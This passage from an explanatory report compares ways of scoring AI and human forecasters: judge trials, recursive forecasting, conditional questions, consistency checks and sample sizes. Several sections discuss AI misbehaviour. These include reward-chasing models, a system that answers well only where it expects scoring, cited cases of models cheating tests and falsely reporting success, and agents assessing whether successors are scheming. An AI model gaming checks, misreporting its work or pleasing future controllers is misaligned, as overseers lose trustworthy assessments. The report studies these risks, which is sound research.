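where value means the reduction in uncertainty, weighted by the importance of each claim. The forecasters in the network cost about 120% as much per question as Van Nostrand, and the ratio was about 0.72. They therefore delivered roughly 0.72 × 1.2 ≈ 86% of her value at a higher price. The online group had a negative ratio, because its forecasts were worse than her first guesses.

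On these figures, it was cheaper to ask her directly. The method makes sense if the judge's time is scarce, since many forecasters can work at once. It could also become cheaper with fewer forecasts, because most of the improvement came from the first two on each question. But the result rests on eight claims, one judge and estimates of what the participants' time was worth, and it leaves out the organisers' time. In two earlier trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, forecasters had predicted her verdicts poorly.

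Another weakness in the design was that the forecasters could influence the verdicts they were predicting. Before reaching those verdicts, Van Nostrand saved time by reading a list of the forecasters' sources and evidence, with their opinions removed. She later researched two of the claims for another three hours each and reread her notes on the others, and her verdicts hardly changed. This suggests that her judgments were consistent, though they could still have been wrong.

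A reader of the report objected that a forecaster who thinks the judge is biased earns nothing by pointing it out. The organisers suggested asking forecasters for their own opinions as well as their predictions, because someone who can predict the judge accurately and still disagrees may know something the judge does not. They also noted that a good average score could hide a costly failure. If a venture capitalist rejects 99 of every 100 start-ups, a crowd that always predicts rejection will be right 99% of the time but miss the one investment that makes the money.

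### Forecasting one's own next forecast

An AI forecaster may also be able to make a good long-range forecast but have no incentive to. In *Recursive forecasting* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Arun imagines a model whose developers always rewarded it soon after it answered. They could reward accuracy on questions that resolved within a month, but on longer ones they could reward only answers that looked good at the time. If the model mainly pursues its next reward, it may answer a three-month question with impressive reasoning and a poor forecast.

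Arun proposes splitting the question into short steps. At each step the model predicts its next forecast, and the developers reward it when that forecast arrives. They compare only the last forecast with the outcome. Suppose the question is whether a certain candidate will win an election on 7 November. On 7 August the model predicts that its September forecast is equally likely to be 70% or 40%, depending on how the campaign goes, so its August forecast is 55%. The table shows how the developers would score the forecasts if they then rose and the candidate won.

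| Date of forecast | Forecast | Scored against | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 55% | September's forecast, 70% | 0.0225 |
| 7 September | 70% | October's forecast, 80% | 0.01 |
| 7 October | 80% | The result, 100% | 0.04 |

The model minimises its expected squared error by stating the average of the forecasts it thinks it might make next. October's best forecast is the chance of victory given what the model knows in October. September's is the expected value of October's, and August's is the expected value of September's. By the laws of probability, August's forecast therefore equals the chance of victory given what the model knows in August. This is the relation behind the EXPEVIDENCE consistency check, applied to a series of forecasts over time. Arun compares the scheme to temporal difference learning, an established way of training AI systems in which each estimate is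 adjusted towards the next.

Only the last step compares a forecast with the actual outcome. A question that never resolves has no such step, so the model could say 50% every month and never make an error. For questions that do resolve, the scheme brings rewards sooner, but the outcome takes just as long to arrive. A forecast for 2100 made in yearly steps could earn its first reward next year, but only for matching a later forecast.

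Arun describes several other ways the chain could break, and presents no experiments that would show how serious they are:

- The model may not believe that the developers will follow through, and may go back to writing answers that look good immediately.
- Biases can accumulate. If the model leans two points towards optimism at each step and expects its later self to do the same, October's forecast will be two points too high, September's four and August's six. Training should gradually correct this, because each forecast will tend to be higher than the next.
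- The measured result can differ from the real one. If developers ask which auditing method will best detect dangerous models and test the methods on models they built for practice, the forecaster has a reason to recommend the method that does best on those.
- A forecast can bring about its own result, as in the earlier example of the bank, for instance by convincing AI companies that their rivals will speed up.
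- On a question about AI taking control from humans, the model may expect the AI systems in charge afterwards to decide its reward, and try to please them.

The last of these makes the method a poor fit for the tournament's questions about extinction from AI. The method also has no effect on a model whose behavior is aimed at something other than reward, such as pleasing the user.

### When the condition never occurs

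Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, which tell them what to expect from each option. Suppose a forecaster gives a stock-market crash a 20% chance if the Democrats win the next election and a 12% chance if the Republicans do. If the Republicans win, the second forecast resolves and the first never will. Alexander notes that a prediction market has to refund everyone who bet on the branch that did not happen. Nobody can therefore score the eight-point difference between the forecasts, which a voter might care about.

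The incentive to be accurate also weakens as the condition becomes less likely. If the condition has probability q, and a forecaster who believes r states p instead, the expected cost in Brier points is

q(p − r)².

Misstating an ordinary forecast by 20 points worsens a forecaster's score by 0.04 on average. If the forecast depends on a condition that has only a 5% chance of occurring, the same misstatement worsens the score by 0.002, and if everyone knows the condition will not occur, it has no effect. Forecasters therefore have the least to lose by being careless on questions conditional on drastic policies, which governments rarely adopt.

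Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a decision-maker's question. Karger and colleagues use the example of a mask mandate, which a government is more likely to impose when an outbreak is severe. The invented figures below show the effect when severe and mild outbreaks are equally likely.

| | Severe outbreak | Mild outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mandate | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 200,000 |
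| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 180,000 |

If there is a mandate, the outbreak has an 80% chance of being severe, and the expected death toll is 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000. If there is no mandate, the chance is 20%, and the expected toll is 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000. The mandate reduces deaths by a tenth whether or not the outbreak is severe, and imposing it regardless of severity would save 30,000 lives on average. But comparing the two forecasts, which are both correct, makes it look as though the mandate causes 84,000 deaths, because mandates are more likely when outbreaks are severe.

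Karger and colleagues avoided this confusion in their COVID-19 study by asking what would happen if the government imposed each policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. The answers describe each policy's effect, but the questions resolve only if the government imposes that policy at that moment, so the study needed reciprocal scoring.

AI forecasters can try another method, which Alexander heard about from forecasting researchers. They can make separate forecasts for every combination of circumstances that might matter, such as the state of the economy or whether the country is at war, and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which would be absurd to ask of a person but would take an AI system only computing time. At least one company does something similar. No study has measured how well this method works. AI has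 matched superforecasters on ordinary short-range questions, but that is little guide here because conditional questions have been harder for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute is testing conditional and causal forecasts in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times, so they can compare the outcomes with and without the change and score forecasts of the difference. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game. He sees no obvious reason why conditional and causal questions should add more difficulty in one than in the other, but researchers cannot test that assumption within the game.

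## What each method detects: a worked comparison

Researchers can estimate the true probability of an event in a game by replaying the game many times, but most real events happen only once, so nobody can check a forecast of them against the true probability. This comparison therefore uses invented forecasters and assumes the true probabilities. We can then calculate which errors a consistency check finds, which ones we can find by comparing forecasts with outcomes, and how many questions each method needs.

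### Four forecasters and one event

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, so its opposite has a chance of 30%. Four forecasters each state a probability for both. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on each, and any error in a stated probability adds the square of that error to the expected score. The table gives the mean of each forecaster's two expected scores.

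| Forecaster | Event | Opposite | Consistency check | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.7 | 0.3 | passes | 0.21 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 0.4 | fails | 0.215 |
| Uncommitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | passes | 0.25 |
| Mistaken | 0.3 | 0.7 | passes | 0.37 |

Only the careless forecaster fails the check, yet it is the second most accurate of the four. Its avoidable error is 0.005, while the mistaken forecaster's is 0.16. Someone who used the check to decide whom to trust would reject the careless forecaster and keep the mistaken one.

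The careless forecaster fails narrowly. A bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.011 against its two answers, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* sets the threshold at 0.01. All four forecasters would have passed under the looser 2023 threshold, which allowed totals of up to 120%.

A single outcome would not rank the forecasters reliably either, because in three cases out of ten the event does not happen, and then the mistaken forecaster gets the best score.

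### How many outcomes a comparison needs

Take two forecasters who answer a series of questions, each with a true chance of 70%. One always says 0.7 and the other always says 0.6. When the event happens, they score 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster leads by 0.07. When it does not, they score 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster trails by 0.13. The average lead is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

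The lead takes one of two values 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092, about nine times the average lead. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the general formula for the variance, 4q(1 − q)(p − p′)², where p and p′ are the two forecasts.

Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the average lead shrinks to 0.092/√n. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For a two-sided test, the expected lead then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations above zero, so

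n = (2.80 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660.

When a test has few questions, a worse forecaster can beat a better one by luck. MacKay calculated that with 100 questions about events whose true chance is 50%, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities. With 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation for deciding how many questions a new test of language models should contain.

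The required number can also be much larger than 660. For *Foresight Arena*, a prediction-market contest, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) assumed that a forecaster typically differs from the market price by 15 points. Detecting an average lead of 0.01 over the market then takes 1,392 questions, even with a one-sided test, which needs fewer questions than a two-sided test. Wider disagreement with the market raises the required number because it adds noise while the lead stays at 0.01.

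When one forecaster knows the true probability, the number of events needed to tell the two forecasters apart is inversely proportional to the square of the other's error. Using outcomes, it would take about 41 events to tell the mistaken forecaster from the informed one, and about 165 for the uncommitted forecaster. The careless forecaster would again take about 660 events, whereas the consistency check needed two answers. Repeating the consistency check would not detect the mistaken forecaster, however many times it was done.

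All these figures assume independent questions. Suppose instead that the questions come in groups of ten, each about the consequences of one election, and that the leads within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The required number of questions then rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 660 to about 1,850.

If the correlation runs through the whole set, adding questions may never be enough. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the variance of an average of N equally correlated errors as

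σ²/N + ((N − 1)/N) × ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance of one error and ρ the correlation between any two. As N grows, this approaches ρσ² instead of zero. The formula applies equally to leads. In the example the variance has to fall to σ²/660, so a correlation above 1/660, or about 0.0015, between every pair of questions puts the target out of reach. This is also why a forecaster who bets everything on one scenario can win a long series.

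Real contests are often too small to detect the differences they are meant to measure. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kick-off. Their average scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. None of the 21 comparisons between two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

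### What each method finds and misses

The four forecasters make simple errors on a single event. The table extends the comparison to other kinds of error and questions where "error" may not be the right word.

| Case | Consistency check | Scoring by outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Finds it quickly if related answers err differently | Finds it after many questions |
| Shared bias | Misses it if the biased answers fit together | Finds it on the kinds of question that resolve |
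| Coherent false picture | Misses it | Finds it if the picture leads to wrong forecasts before the deadline |
| Copied opinion | Misses it if the source is consistent | Gives the copier the source's score, unless someone compares the two |
| Questions of value | Finds conflicts between principles and decisions, but not which to change | Does not apply, because no event settles them |
| Good answers only where the system expects a score | Misses it unless scored and unscored answers conflict | Misses it |

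Consistency checks have the clearest advantage in detecting random error. Suppose each answer is ten points too high or too low, independently and with equal chances. Half of all pairs will add up to 80% or 120% instead of 100%, so checking five pairs would reveal the problem 97% of the time. Establishing the same thing from outcomes would take roughly 660 questions.

Whether a consistency check finds a bias depends on the cause of the bias. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. If a model is biased towards answering "yes" however the question is worded, it will overstate the probability of both an event and its opposite, and a 12-point bias will make the two probabilities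 add up to 124%. If the model instead overestimates how likely events are to happen, it will overstate the probability of the event and understate that of its opposite by the same amount. The two will still add up to 100%, so the check will miss the bias. Comparing forecasts with outcomes reveals the bias in both cases.

Spiro also found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors and concluded that they act almost as a single forecaster. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and sharing the same outcomes makes the models' errors correlate to some extent automatically. If half the events happened and two forecasters' answers varied independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. The models' shared tendency towards "yes" is better evidence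 of a common flaw.

Asking several models helps only if they disagree. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity to explain why:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − average squared distance from the average forecast.

Averaging forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6 improves the score by 0.01, while averaging two forecasts of 0.3 gives no improvement. In the World Cup study, the models' forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.943, and averaging all seven improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best set of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the set's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok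 4 ranked only third on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others.

The mistaken forecaster's beliefs are consistent but false, as are some of the labellings. Outcomes reveal such errors only when the false beliefs or labels lead to different forecasts than true ones would. In the earlier example of a disaster in 2060, revealing the error could take decades.

Copying can look like skill on both tests. MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup prediction tournament by 0.002, and the runner-up had submitted bookmakers' odds throughout. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, like ForecastBench, score forecasts relative to the market, so repeating the market price scores zero. This remedy requires knowing which source a forecaster might copy. In the World Cup study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497 with web access shortly before kick-off, and the bookmakers' odds scored 0.498. The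 models' explanations mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often with web access than without, so some of that accuracy may have come from the bookmakers.

A consistency check can still be used on questions of value, to test whether a person's decisions match their principles. Suppose a judge holds that convicting one innocent person is as bad as acquitting ten guilty ones. The judge should then convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. A judge who would convict at 80% has to change either the principle or the practice, but the check can't determine which. New evidence might later show whether the defendant was guilty, but not whether the ten-to-one ratio was right.

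The hardest case in the table is a system that does its best only where it expects a score. Such a system might answer like the informed forecaster on every question that will resolve and like the mistaken forecaster on the rest. Its expected Brier score would be 0.21, the best possible, and all its pairs would add up to 100%. Testers could choose which answers to score after the system has given them, as the organisers of the trial with a trusted judge did. But a system can often tell from the wording that nobody will ever score a question, such as one about what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted.

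A consistency check between short-range and long-range questions might help. The chance of an event by 2100 cannot be lower than its chance by next year, so a false answer to the long-range question could contradict an honest answer to the short-range one. But such rules usually allow a wide range of answers.

There is little direct evidence on whether current models behave like this when they forecast. The closest evidence comes from developers' own tests of two models from spring 2026, which Bowkis and colleagues cite. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes try to satisfy a check without doing the work, which is a related but different problem.

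### Errors that reviewers would miss

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

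The argument starts from tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about behaviour in real use. Agents that learn from human feedback on these tasks will learn the flaws too. Training also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they overlook. Suppose an agent's early work contains 100 errors that reviewers would notice and 20 that they would miss. If training removes 90 of the first kind and none of the second, the total falls from 120 to 30, but the share that reviewers would miss rises from a sixth to two-thirds, so review becomes a worse guide to the errors that remain.

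Some mistakes may also be unlike any that a human researcher would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later experiments tend to correct errors of judgment in physics, but in alignment the correction could come only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

Combining sound pieces of research can also introduce errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how such agents work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is safe than if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they amount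 to a single piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlations to be stronger in AI research than in human research, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. Other studies make this plausible. In *Multi-agent Scaling*, errors in rough numerical estimates were correlated at 0.70 to 0.95. At 0.70, a hundred estimates are worth about 1.4 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

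Discussion between models may not help either. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, starting each agent with one participant's original answer. In two follow-up analyses, the agents' rate of full agreement was 34 to 44 percentage points higher than the people's. When Shao changed the puzzle so that the models could not rely on a memorised answer, groups of reasoning models agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

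A consistency check could expose the mistake about the ten papers if the agent recognises the shared theory when someone asks about it directly. Suppose it gives the theory a 20% chance of being wrong, and scheming a 50% chance if the theory is wrong. The overall chance of scheming must then be at least 10%, which contradicts an assessment of 0.1%. But the check works only if somebody thinks of the question. If neither the agent nor the reviewers suspect the theory, the agent may give it a 0.01% chance of being wrong, and its numbers will be consistent.

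Outcomes can test the general skill of combining related evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents forecast sets of correlated events. If ten events each have a 90% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 35% if they are independent and 90% if they always occur together, so a forecaster who misjudges the connection will make large errors. Each set gives only one joint result, so a reliable score requires many sets.

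Neither method is much use for detecting errors about what a measurement means. Forecasts of honesty scores could be accurate and consistent even if the test did not measure honesty. Harmful dishonest behaviour would reveal the error, but the assessment is meant to prevent such behaviour.

The argument shows that errors could survive review and both tests, but not how common they would be. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch and that human research contains undetected errors too, but they do not measure whether AI research has more of them. Researchers could begin to find out by planting errors in a collection of papers and counting how many each method finds, much as Bowkis and colleagues propose for testing review. However, this would only test the methods on errors that somebody had been able to think of.

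### From questions that resolve to questions that do not

Anyone who uses forecasting scores to decide whether to trust an unverifiable judgment assumes that a system that does well on questions that resolve will also do well on questions that do not. Bowkis and colleagues discuss this transfer assumption in the context of training. Developers would train an agent on a task they can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it also becomes good at one they cannot grade, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest.

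There is reason to expect some transfer, because both tasks require understanding what drives a model's behaviour, and an agent that has to predict many different results may acquire that understanding. Weighing conflicting evidence and noticing when a conclusion rests on one doubtful assumption are also useful whether or not anyone will check the answer. If a system forecasts badly on questions that resolve, there is little reason to expect better judgment from it elsewhere.

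Some people also point out that models already do well on tasks without clear criteria, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers had a reliable signal to train on. On their account, success at writing is weak evidence of how well models will do on tasks where human judgment is itself flawed.

Their main objection is that a training task can be no better than the measurements it is based on, which here are the existing honesty tests. Nobody can directly confirm that the training transfers to questions with no answer key, because nobody can grade those answers. The tournament on existential risk doesn't provide evidence of transfer either, since short-run accuracy had no clear relation to long-run forecasts.

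The connection between the two tasks also has to hold in deployment. It may fail there even if it held in training, because the agent encounters new kinds of problems. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this because developers can keep training the agent on material from real use. That maintains its performance on the task they can grade, but they still need a reason to think that doing well on that task indicates doing well on the other.

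The assumption that a system's record on resolved questions predicts its accuracy on unresolved ones is most plausible when the only obstacle to checking an answer is time or money. A system that has forecast hundreds of quarterly sales figures well will probably be a reasonable guide to next year's, and if answers are expensive to check, someone could pay to check a sample. The assumption is least plausible when people don't know what a correct answer would look like, because then they can't tell which resolved questions resemble the unresolved one.

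Researchers can test whether forecasting skill transfers to other tasks whose answers can be checked. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using recently finished research projects and problems that an expert can mark but a non-expert cannot. If the models that forecast best also did best on these tasks, that would support relying on forecasting scores for similar work. But someone has to settle a problem before it can serve as a test, so the evidence would come only from questions that people were eventually able to answer.
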